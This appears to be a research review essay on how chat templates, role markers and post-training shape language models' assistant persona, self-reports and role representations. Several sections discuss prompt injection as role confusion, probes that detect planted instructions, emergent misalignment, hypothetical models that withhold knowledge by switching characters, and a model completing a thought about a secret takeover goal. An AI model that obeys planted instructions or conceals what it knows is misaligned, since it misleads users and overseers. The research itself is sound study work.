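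In gpt-oss, most of the claims remained when the researchers masked the two extra template tokens. When they also overwrote the part of the activations that distinguishes the model's own messages, the claims disappeared in both sizes of the model. The internal distinction therefore doesn't need those two tokens, and the model still relies on it when they are missing. But the role marker was still there, so this doesn't show that the distinction would survive in plain text.

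### What this means for self-reports

Researchers sometimes use models' statements about themselves as evidence about self-knowledge or even consciousness. If the same weights produce claims of experience 1% of the time in one format and 15% in another, neither rate can be read directly as a fact about the model. The template suppresses certain statements, but removing it may also make the model write as a narrator instead of as the assistant, so plain-text output can't be treated as the model's unsuppressed account of itself.

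The problem is smaller when a study compares two prompts in the same format. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) finds that chat models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe subjective experience after a prompt that directs their attention to their own processing, but otherwise give their usual denials. A template that is the same in both conditions can't cause this difference on its own, but it can still set the baseline. If the template keeps the rate of experiential statements near 1%, a prompt that only weakens the template's influence, perhaps by drawing the model into a more literary style, will seem to have a large effect.

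Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because their templates differ along with their weights. One model may give more disclaimers than another because its template adds a system message. Researchers should at least publish the exact string that each model received, including any default text, and check whether the ranking of the models changes when the prompts are given as plain text.

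A model's reports about itself are better evidence when researchers can verify them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds a direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. It also asks when nothing has been added, to count false alarms. With its chat template, Gemma 3 27B detected some of the injections and gave no false alarms. It also gave none in plain text without roles, though it detected fewer injections. But when the prompt presented the exchange as a story, or as a conversation between Alice and Bob, the model began to report thoughts that nobody had injected. A narrator would do the same, because a story about an AI examining its own mind is more interesting if the AI finds something.

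The base model, given the questions with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, reported an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The chat model's ability to detect injected thoughts must therefore come from its later training, and some of that ability remains without the template. This is further evidence that a chat model in plain text does more than continue a document as a base model would, at least when the prompt asks a clear question about its present state.

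The same experiments are a reason to treat denials as carefully as claims of experience. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals from the chat model, it detected 63.8% of the injected thoughts instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The chat model had been denying many injected thoughts that it was able to detect. An "I'm just an AI" disclaimer could likewise be a trained habit that hides an accurate report, so it isn't more trustworthy just because the template makes it more common.

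## Relabelling text and imitating a role without its markers

Removing the template deletes every marker. A researcher can also change the markers around a passage while keeping its words the same. If the model then treats the passage differently, the label must be responsible. Another test is to remove the label from the assistant's words and see whether the model still represents them as the assistant's.

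### The same wrong claim in different roles

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed the labels around a single wrong claim shown to nine chat models. The models solved arithmetic problems or logic puzzles, writing their reasoning in marked blocks. Chen and colleagues inserted a mistake into this reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the problems where the model continued for two turns without correcting it. They then told the model to check its reasoning and name anything that looked wrong.

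In the baseline condition they added nothing else. In the other conditions they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, as the output of a tool, or in a system message that presented it as a stored memory. The table shows how often the models explicitly rejected the claim, for seven of the twelve combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each:

| Model and task | No second copy | User message | Tool output | Memory |
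|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one of the relabelled copies raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Models that already caught most mistakes, such as gpt-oss-20b, had little room to improve.

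Conversely, on arithmetic problems that Qwen had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its reasoning block, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim was attributed to the user, a tool or the memory. The researchers wrote the claim in every case.

Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to the role label. Their controls on Qwen's arithmetic problems make that less certain:

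| Where the second copy appeared | Claim rejected |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In the model's reasoning block | 23.3% |
| In square brackets, no role | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE", no role | 36.7% |
| Between neutral markup tags, no role | 40.0% |
| In a user message | 43.3% |
| In a system message, inside a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a system message, inside a "memory" tag | 70.0% |

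Repeating the claim inside the reasoning block made little difference, so repetition alone can't explain the results. But a user message did better than neutral markup by only one problem in 30, and a system message with a nonsense tag did worse. The large improvement came with the word "memory". In Qwen, a visible boundary and a word naming the claim's source seem to matter more than the template's role marker. The user message had a much larger effect in Llama, but Chen and colleagues ran the markup controls only on Qwen.

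The labels also affected what the models wrote about the mistake more than whether they reached the right answer despite it. With no second copy, Qwen's final answer was still right 77% of the time and Llama's 70%, and no condition changed either figure significantly. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's averaged final-layer activations to predict whether the model would reject the claim. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. With only 30 problems and vectors of 8,192 numbers, a probe could easily miss a real difference, so the internal cause remains unknown.

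### Renaming the assistant

Chen and colleagues did not change the assistant's own marker. A direct test of the assistant representation would keep a reply fixed, replace "assistant" in its header with "user", "pirate" or "Alice", and compare the activations on the words of the reply. There is little evidence of this kind. In the experiments on injected thoughts, a chat model began to give false reports when the prompt turned the exchange into a conversation between Alice and Bob, but that prompt changed the whole format, and the researchers measured the model's reports, not its activations.

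The closest activation-level evidence comes from a study that varies the speaker's perspective while keeping the role marker fixed. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked why chat models are unconvincing when developers use them to simulate users for testing other systems. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They defined the user direction as the average difference between the activations at the first token of the two reflections.

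To test the user direction, Jeong and colleagues asked the model to write a request for each of 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, without telling it to sound like a user. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave out information. The average score was 1.51 without steering and 3.76 with the direction added at layer 11. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05 and produced long, orderly instructions.

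The user direction also pointed away from most of 20 assistant-like traits, and furthest from "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". The cosines were small, though, and the direction pointed slightly towards a few traits, including "patient" and "deferential". Qwen wrote both kinds of reflection as its own response, so both presumably followed the same assistant header. If so, the model can represent a user's perspective in the assistant's turn. It is still unknown how the model would represent the same words under a different header.

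*Slot Machines* (2026) tests whether models store facts about the user and the assistant separately from facts about other people. When either speaker described itself in a conversation, the models represented its traits in almost the same way as a third person's. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B didn't treat self-descriptions differently either. The role marker therefore doesn't seem to make a model store the assistant's description of itself separately, though the model might still record who is speaking in some other way.

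### Probes that can learn only the tags

A role probe trained on real conversations may learn how users and assistants write instead of which tags surround their text. (A role's tags are the template tokens that open and close its text.)

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, train their probe on text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text, up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output. Because the five copies of a passage have identical words, the probe has to learn to tell them apart by how the tags affect the activations of the words between them.

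Position could still give the answer away, since many templates put the assistant's reply after a block of reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore added random filler in front of the other roles' text to even out the positions. They also excluded the activations of the tags themselves. The probe then turns the activation $h$ of each remaining token into a probability for every role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}},$$

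where training sets the vectors $w_r$ and the numbers $b_r$. They call the probability of the assistant role "Assistantness" and name the others in the same way.

The probe's probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't show that a token fits none of the roles. Raw scores of 2, 0 and −1 for three roles give the leading role a probability of 84%, and so do raw scores of −3, −5 and −6. A high probability means that a token looks more like one role than like the others, but it may not look much like any of them.

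### A conversation about tomatoes

Ye and colleagues tried the probe on a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. The model writes some reasoning and a reply each time. They ran the same text through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with one pair of user tags around the whole conversation. Here are the average probabilities the probe gave to the role that originally produced each kind of text:

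| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All inside user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages, as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's reasoning, as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's replies, as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The paper's appendix lists 82% for the reasoning without tags. Even inside user tags, the replies scored only 1% as user text. Although the probe had learned only the effect of tags, its readings barely changed when the tags were missing or wrong.

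Ye and colleagues conclude from this that tags and style both affect the same internal role feature, and that style overrides tags when the two conflict. "Style" here has to cover more than tone and phrasing, because the probe could also be responding to other cues. The reasoning names the user both times, beginning "The user wants", and the replies follow the questions they answer.

A later test shows the effect of phrasing more clearly. Ye and colleagues reworded passages that were in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning style and inside user tags, removing the typical phrasing but keeping the argument. The average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%, and the probe now classified the text mostly as a user's.

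The tomato conversation is only one example, so they repeated the experiment with 200 real conversations and four models. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies. This time the wrong tags were those for tool output:

| Model | User text as user, correct tags | The same, tool tags | Assistant text as assistant, correct tags | The same, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
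| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

For assistant text, the figures under tool tags never fall below 85%, whereas they would be near zero if the tags controlled the reading. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern across the layers, with untagged text often scoring between the other two conditions.

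They overstate slightly in describing the tags as nearly invisible for assistant text. Changes look small when percentages are close to 100. In gpt-oss-20b, the drop from 96.8% to 85.1% cuts the odds of the assistant role from about 30 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but a fivefold change in the odds is noticeable.

The mislabelled versions also put the tags at a disadvantage. Each message normally has its own marker just before it, but these versions had only one opening tag, at the start of the conversation, so an assistant reply could come hundreds of tokens after the tag meant to relabel it. This matters less for a user's first message, which directly follows the tag and still mostly reads as a user's. Giving every message its own wrong marker would compare the effects of label and style more fairly, and would also provide the missing test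 of a renamed assistant.

Position seems to mark text as belonging to the system role, as style does for the other roles. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, with its correct tags, at token 100. The system prompt scored only about 5% as system text, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They found this in one model and caution that training on system prompts varies between models.

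### One role feature or several correlated ones

A probe can respond to both tags and style even if the model represents them separately. Suppose the user tags shift activations by $t = (1, 0)$ and a user's way of writing shifts them by $s = (0, 3)$. The two directions are perpendicular, so they have nothing in common. Now suppose that, in ordinary text, the second coordinate tends to be low when the first is high. A classifier can cancel some of this background variation by adding the coordinates together, which corresponds to the weights $w = (1, 1)$. Then

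$$w \cdot t = 1, \qquad w \cdot s = 3.$$

This probe was trained only on tags, yet it responds three times as strongly to style as to tags. Someone looking only at its output would conclude that style and tags share a feature and that style dominates it. Ye and colleagues allow for something like this in a footnote, where they call the features the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

Some evidence links the readings to the model's behaviour. In 160 prompts, the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, and gpt-oss-20b could follow only one. The ratio of the system and user scores predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with an AUROC of 0.74. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Using the number of tokens in the prompt as the predictor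 gave 0.59. The scores therefore help predict the model's behaviour, but a correlated feature could be driving it.

An intervention would test more convincingly whether the probe has found what the model uses to tell who wrote a text. Researchers could shift the activations on a fixed reply along the probe's assistant direction, then ask the model who wrote the reply. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* reports a similar experiment on gpt-oss, though not with a role probe's directions. Overwriting the part of the activations that marks the model's own messages made the model stop claiming them.

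A high assistant score from the probe might also partly reflect the model's familiarity with its own writing. Each model in the larger test had written the replies itself, and *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a post-trained model can recognise its own writing from a sentence or two, among texts by people and other models. Replies written by people or by a different model would help separate familiarity from the assistant role, but Ye and colleagues deliberately avoided them to keep the style true to each model.

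### A role is not a character

In these experiments, the assistant role means the part of the string where the model answers the user, largely regardless of what sort of character is answering. A model that plays a pirate still writes between assistant tags, so the role probe might well give gardening advice in pirate dialect a high assistant score, while the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues should give it a low one.

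Danilov and colleagues studied characters role-played by Gemma. The characters all spoke after the same "model" marker, but their latents differed. There is no reason to expect a role probe trained on tags to detect those differences.

Role and character would be easy to measure together. A researcher could write the tomato advice once in the assistant's voice and once in a pirate's, place each version inside assistant tags and then user tags, and compute both the role score and the projection onto the Assistant Axis. If the pirate's advice scored high as assistant text but low on the axis, role and character would be separate, and we could learn little from Ye and colleagues' findings about how the model represents the character. If both measures fell together, the probe's assistant score would depend a good deal on the character's manner.

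### The same kind of probe in newer models

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used role probes to look for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document the model is supposed to process. They trained new probes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B on web documents, presenting the same text in different roles. They then used the probes to measure how much each document looked like system text, comparing 2,000 documents with planted instructions against 1,000 harmless ones for each model. Every prompt had the same system message and layout.

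| Documents compared with the harmless ones | Qwen, AUROC | Gemma, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All with planted instructions | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Those whose instructions the model followed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Those whose instructions it did not follow | 0.631 | 0.757 |

Because the template was identical in all these prompts, only the content of the documents could raise or lower the score. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' claim that words can change a role reading even when the markers stay the same, and extends it to two more recent models. For security, this means developers can't rely on role markers alone to keep a model from giving untrusted text too much authority.

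The support is limited, though. Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to the system role, so their results don't show what makes text look like the assistant's. They call this use of the probes exploratory and note that differences in wording, length or the type of planted instruction might explain part of the gap between the groups. In both models, a measure of attention to the untrusted text was better than the role probe at separating the instructions the model followed from those it didn't (0.949 in Qwen and 0.887 in Gemma).

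### Reading a reply and starting one

Chat models give fewer disclaimers without their template, 36% compared with 53%, which may seem odd if style is enough to make text look like the assistant's. One possible explanation is that the two experiments examine the model at different points. Ye and colleagues apply their probe to existing replies, which already have a style. A model about to start a reply has not yet written any text that could show a style, so it has to rely on the markers and the question.

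We can picture this as evidence that builds up. Let $L_n$ be the log odds that the text after the question is an assistant's reply, given its first $n$ words:

$$L_n = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

The starting value $L_0$ comes from the markers and the question, and each word adds some evidence $e_i$. Suppose $L_0$ is 4 with the assistant header and −1 without it, and every word in the assistant's style adds 0.2. The probability of an assistant's reply is then:

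| Words of the reply so far | With header | Without header |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how both findings could be true. A probe averaged over a long reply would find hardly any difference between the formats. But a model writing from scratch without the header would often begin an essay or a story, and that early choice of genre can determine the rest of the text. For example, if ten words of an essay each subtract 0.2, the probability falls from 27% to about 5% without the header but is still 88% with it.

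Some existing measurements fit this account. When Ye and colleagues measured reasoning-style text inside user tags token by token, its reasoning score started low and rose quickly. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* describes a similar change when a model reads, under its default assistant prompt, text that it wrote earlier while playing a character. The model predicts the text much worse than usual at first, and its predictions improve only as evidence for the character accumulates. The patching experiment in Gemma 2 also fits, since the chat model's activations at template tokens mattered most for the first few words of a reply.

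The relabelling results also fit, at least loosely. A claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 is short and could come from anyone, so the surrounding text can have more influence on how the model treats it. A header inserted halfway through a harmful reply can make a model refuse, but that header opens a new turn, in which the model has not yet written anything.

With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming most of its earlier messages as its own when researchers removed the empty reasoning blocks, even though the messages were complete and their style hadn't changed. This doesn't fit the account above, on which the finished text should have made up for the missing markers. Explicit claims of authorship may depend on something other than the role feature, or markers may keep more of their influence than the role probes suggest.

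The explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could take replies that a chat model wrote inside its template and have the model continue from the first 0, 5, 20 or 100 words, with and without the markers. They would record the role probe's score on the given words and the rate of disclaimers in the continuation. If the explanation is right, the difference in disclaimer rate between the formats should shrink as the model is given more words, provided those words don't already include the disclaimer. If the model still disclaimed much less without markers after 100 words that the probe classified as the assistant's, reconciling the two findings would require a different explanation.

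## What base models already have of the assistant

If wording alone can make a reply look like the assistant's, a model could have learned to recognise such text before it saw any template. Two earlier results hint at this. OpenAI found its assistant persona latent with an autoencoder trained on a base model, and Maczan's base models gave "I'm just an AI" disclaimers 12% of the time. Other researchers have since read base models' activations, steered the models, and trained small additions that make them behave as assistants.

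### The same components in base Gemma

Google has released both the base and the chat version of Gemma 2 27B, so Lu and colleagues could repeat their analysis of characters on the base model. They ran it on the responses that the chat model had already written for each role, rather than having it play the roles itself. They then averaged its activations over those responses and ran the same principal component analysis.

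The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. The default assistant again fell at one end of the first component. The ranking of individual roles was less stable. Of the five most extreme roles at each end, the two models shared only bohemian, bard and engineer. With more than 400 role vectors, though, a small change can easily reorder the extremes.

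Lu and colleagues also compared the two models' vectors role by role, and every pair had a cosine above 0.99. This may be weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because activations often share a large part whatever the text. In an invented two-dimensional example, a pirate at (100, 5) and a ghost at (100, −5) have a cosine of 0.995, although their second coordinates, the only ones that differ, have opposite signs. If the comparison used vectors like these, even two different characters could have had a cosine above 0.99. The components are better evidence because the analysis first subtracts the average of all roles.

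The main caveat is that the chat model wrote the responses. A base model will represent a ghost's lament and a consultant's advice differently, as it would any two kinds of prose. The default assistant may fall at the consultants' end simply because its responses read like a consultant's. This result doesn't show whether the base model would ever produce such a character on its own.

One could check this by describing each response with a few simple properties, such as sentence length and vocabulary, and running the component analysis on those. If the roles came out in the same order, the order would come more from the texts than from Gemma. The high cosines would still show that chat training hardly moved the directions along which the model represents these differences.

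### Steering base models along the chat model's axis

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis affects what a base model writes. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. Without a chat template, the base models continued one of five openings, three about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two about traits ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). For each opening and steering strength, they collected 400 continuations of up to 512 tokens, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted into categories.

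Steering towards the assistant made both models describe more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and significantly fewer religious or spiritual ones. Both also listed more agreeable traits, such as kind and helpful. Gemma mentioned fewer energetic and anxious traits, while Llama mentioned fewer creative and curious ones.

The direction therefore has a related meaning in the base models, even though neither had learned to answer as an assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters and gains further associations, such as being an AI, during later training. The results support the claim about human characters fairly directly. The claim about later training is plausible, but the test was not well suited to it, because "My job is to" invites a human answer and the ten categories for purpose include coaching, medicine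 and religion but nothing for AIs or computer programs. A continuation about a chatbot would have fallen under "other". Such answers were probably rare, since the researchers drew up the categories after summarising the continuations, but a count would show whether they were.

Steering along the axis might also be changing the kind of document the model writes rather than the character. Many web pages that contain "My job is to" are professional profiles, and steering from a spiritual healer's page towards a financial adviser's would produce much the same shift.

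### Training vectors on a frozen base model

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, takes a more direct approach. Its author used training to search for vectors that would turn Qwen3-4B-Base into an assistant. The weights of the base model stayed fixed. In the simplest version, each of the 36 layers gets one vector $v^{(l)}$, which is added to the activation at every token, and training chooses the vectors that minimise

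$$-\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, v) \;+\; \lambda \sum_l \|v^{(l)}\|^2 .$$

The first term falls as the model gets better at predicting a set of example conversations, and the second keeps the vectors short. The best results came from three vectors per layer, or 108 in total, with about 276,000 trained parameters in a model of about 4 billion. The example conversations came from the public dataset used to train the Tülu 3 chat models. The eleven runs used between 100 and 20,000 examples, and two of them produced only gibberish.

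Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the working versions on 25 short tasks for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending the turn properly. The best came close to the official chat version of Qwen3-4B, and the steered model consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. It was weakest at ending its turn, though it did this far more reliably than the base model without the vectors. With one set of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times its normal strength, the model typically got through six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages too.

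The prompts appear to have used plain labels rather than Qwen's ChatML. The evaluation counted it as a failure when the model wrote "user:" on a new line, and a proper reply had to end with an end-of-text token. The experiment therefore produced an assistant without the chat template, but still with role labels. Role words may also be part of how the vectors work. Vectors trained on up to 5,000 conversations were most similar to the token "user" in many layers, and those trained on 20,000 to "assistant". Since the vectors are added at every token, they could be acting partly as a constant role label.

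The post concludes that the base model already contained the representations an assistant needs, and that later training mostly selects and reinforces them. The small number of trained values supports this, because a vector of this size could not have given the model knowledge of the history of France. The knowledge in its answers must therefore come from the base model.

But the assistant's manner and identity, which are what matter here, take up much less room. Even at one byte per number, 276,000 numbers occupy as much space as a text of about 45,000 words, which is plenty for "I am an AI assistant" and a few habits of style. The author also found that vectors at three times their normal strength made the model write nearly the same Spanish text whatever the input. A vector that strong clearly determines the text itself instead of selecting among the model's possible responses. At normal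 strength, it may do both to some extent.

One way to test how much the vectors can add would be to train vectors of the same size to make the base model imitate a character that can't have occurred in its training data, with an invented name, history and set of verbal habits. If that worked just as well, success with the assistant would be weak evidence of what the base model already had. The axis of Lu and colleagues avoids this problem, because nobody trained it to make a base model write in a particular way. But it also has a weaker effect, making the model write as a therapist or consultant rather than as an AI that takes turns.

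### The persona selection model

These findings fit the general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). A base model has to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it learns to simulate them. Later training selects one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. On this view, the assistant header is a cue about which character speaks next, much like a name in a play script.

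Marks and colleagues point out that base models can serve as simple assistants without further training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model continued the pattern.

A strong version of the account treats training as a way of updating beliefs about the character. If the model learns to give reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of each possible character $c$ changes according to

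$$P(c \mid x, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c).$$

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a shift in which character the assistant is likely to be. In an example with invented numbers, the assistant is at first 90% likely to be careful, 9% careless and 1% malicious. When asked for ordinary code, these characters would insert a security hole 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time. After training on one reply with such a hole, the probabilities become about 9%, 43% and 48%. The malicious character is now the most likely, and it would misbehave in other situations too.

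The same formula explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A careful character would also write insecure code when asked, so the reply is no longer evidence against a careful character. Real training doesn't literally apply this formula, and Marks and colleagues consider the strong version somewhat too strong. But the formula correctly predicts that training on the same reply can have different effects depending on the request.

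Marks and colleagues give several other kinds of evidence that the assistant draws on what the base model already learned. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of German responses. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Such mistakes make sense if the assistant is built from human characters. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also usually work on the chat model made from it, so the two models represent many concepts in the same way. Marks and colleagues caution that inherited representations may simply be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

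They also cite the Assistant Axis and say that the same axis exists in the base models. That claim goes a little beyond the experiments, which either ran the base models on the chat model's text or applied an axis taken from a chat model to them.

Some behaviour looks less like that of any human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a coherent character and failed, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. That may well be right, but odd responses can't be evidence against this account if it treats all of them as failed simulations.

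### What else might be behind the assistant

Even if the assistant is a character, something else in the model could also have goals. Marks and colleagues compare several views:

| View | What produces the assistant | Could it override the assistant's character? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | An alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons | Yes, and it might drop the act entirely |
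| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks | Only through its choice of character |
| Actor | Another human-like character playing the assistant | Yes, if the actor is unfaithful to the part |
| Narrative | A story in which the assistant appears | Yes, if the plot requires the assistant to change |
| Operating system | A neutral simulator with no goals | No |

A router could mislead people even if none of its characters is dishonest. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards it for giving knowledgeable answers but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, but the system would still be withholding information it could have given as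 Alice.

Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence decides between these views. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued as if the words were part of a programming notebook. An agent with its own goals would have little reason to do this, which counts against the strongest shoggoth view. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax. Nothing in the text suggested an assistant, so a pure predictor would have written the next step.

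### Does the assistant have a privileged status?

In a chat template, the user and the assistant are equally characters for the model to predict. Later training usually treats them differently, because developers score only the assistant's tokens and use the user's messages as context. After that, the assistant might remain one character among many, confined to its own turns, or its traits might spread to everything the model predicts.

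Marks and colleagues test this with prompts in which a user writes that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one harmless and one harmful. The prompt breaks off at "it came up", so the next word is still part of the user's message, and a fair coin should give each task an even chance. In one example, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Its base model was close to even across many such prompts.

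*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* repeats the test on open models with 100 pairs of tasks. Each pair appears in four versions, which vary the order of the tasks and which one goes with heads, so a general liking for the word "heads" cancels out. Most base models were close to 50%. These are six of the chat models:

| Chat model | Probability of the harmless task |
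|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% |

The study measured chat models both in plain text and inside an unfinished user turn of their template. Neither format was consistently stronger, and neither contained an assistant header after the coin flip. This is some of the clearest evidence that a trait of the assistant can affect a model's predictions where no header announces the assistant. (The base models saw only plain text, but because the chat models saw it too, the comparison between them is fair.)

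The preference also seems to be the assistant's. When the same chat models were asked which task they would rather perform, the harmful tasks they disfavoured most tended to tilt the coin most. The correlation was 0.62 across all six models, though only two showed a clear relationship individually. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice reversed the tilt, so the coin favoured the harmful task, even though the users in that training data made ordinary requests. This change would be hard to explain if the model had only learned from its training what users are like.

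In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions, the preference appeared in the second stage of chat training. The coin stayed roughly fair after the first stage, which used example conversations, and became sharply biased after the second, which used pairs of better and worse replies. A sister model went through the same stages, but its pairs compared strong and weak reasoning instead of good and bad conduct, and it never developed the bias. In both models, then, training on a chat format was not enough to produce the preference.

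All this gives the assistant a privileged status in one respect, but perhaps not over the user in particular. The study leaves open whether the coin flip would also be biased in a story about two strangers. If so, training would have made the model expect harmless outcomes in general. Reversing the test, so that the assistant flips the coin and the user has strong preferences, would also help. An equal bias towards the user's wishes would suggest that any vivid character can influence the other character's turns.

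### Chat transcripts in pre-training data

A base model has not learned a chat template, but its training data may include a lot of text by and about assistants. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 all came out after ChatGPT, when people were already posting conversations with chatbots online and writing about how chatbots behave. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots influences the characters that current ones play, and that this may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that later models use.

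A base model probably learns different things from transcripts than from writing about AI. It could learn the assistant's format and voice together from transcripts, which show the words that follow a label such as "Assistant:". It learns what an AI is supposed to be like from articles and novels. When Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought with making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged this particular goal. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added more descriptions of badly or well-behaved AIs to the pre-training data and found that the finished assistant behaved correspondingly worse or better.

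It is unclear how much of this text there is. Marks and colleagues discuss the influence but don't quantify it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) states that the data used to train Anthropic's production assistant was not part of Claude 4 Sonnet's pre-training corpus. The corpus could still have included transcripts that users had posted on the web.

Even a tiny share of chat transcripts in the training data could matter. If they made up one token in ten thousand, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would contain a billion of them, or two million conversations of 500 tokens each. Training the vectors for Qwen3-4B-Base took about a thousand conversations, although training a few vectors only on conversations is very different from training a model on conversations scattered among trillions of other tokens.

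A base model that picked up the assistant's voice from ChatGPT transcripts still shows that a model can have that voice before anyone trains it on its own template, but it doesn't show that the voice comes from human writing. The 2021 experiment is more useful for that question because it predates ChatGPT, and so is the finding that steering produces therapist and consultant personas. Neither is conclusive, because stories about robots and scripts of customer service calls are much older than chatbots. A better test would train two base models on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out documents that mention AI assistants, and then compare the models' components and their behaviour under steering.

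### A new feature or a new trigger

The crosscoder of Minder and colleagues couldn't show whether chat training changes the assistant feature itself or only gives it a new trigger, such as the header. Training could also do both, and the three possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What training changed | Steering a base model along the chat model's axis | Chat model in text with no assistant header |
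|---|---|---|
| Only the trigger | Gives the complete assistant, including the AI identity | Behaves like the base model |
| Only the feature | Gives a different character, or only part of the assistant | May differ wherever the feature was already active |
| Both | Gives part of the assistant | May differ, and the header has an additional effect |

The evidence best supports the last row. Steering base models produced personas of helpful professionals, but apparently not of an AI. Even without a header, chat models differ from their base models in both their disclaimers and the coin flips. Adding the template increases the disclaimers further.

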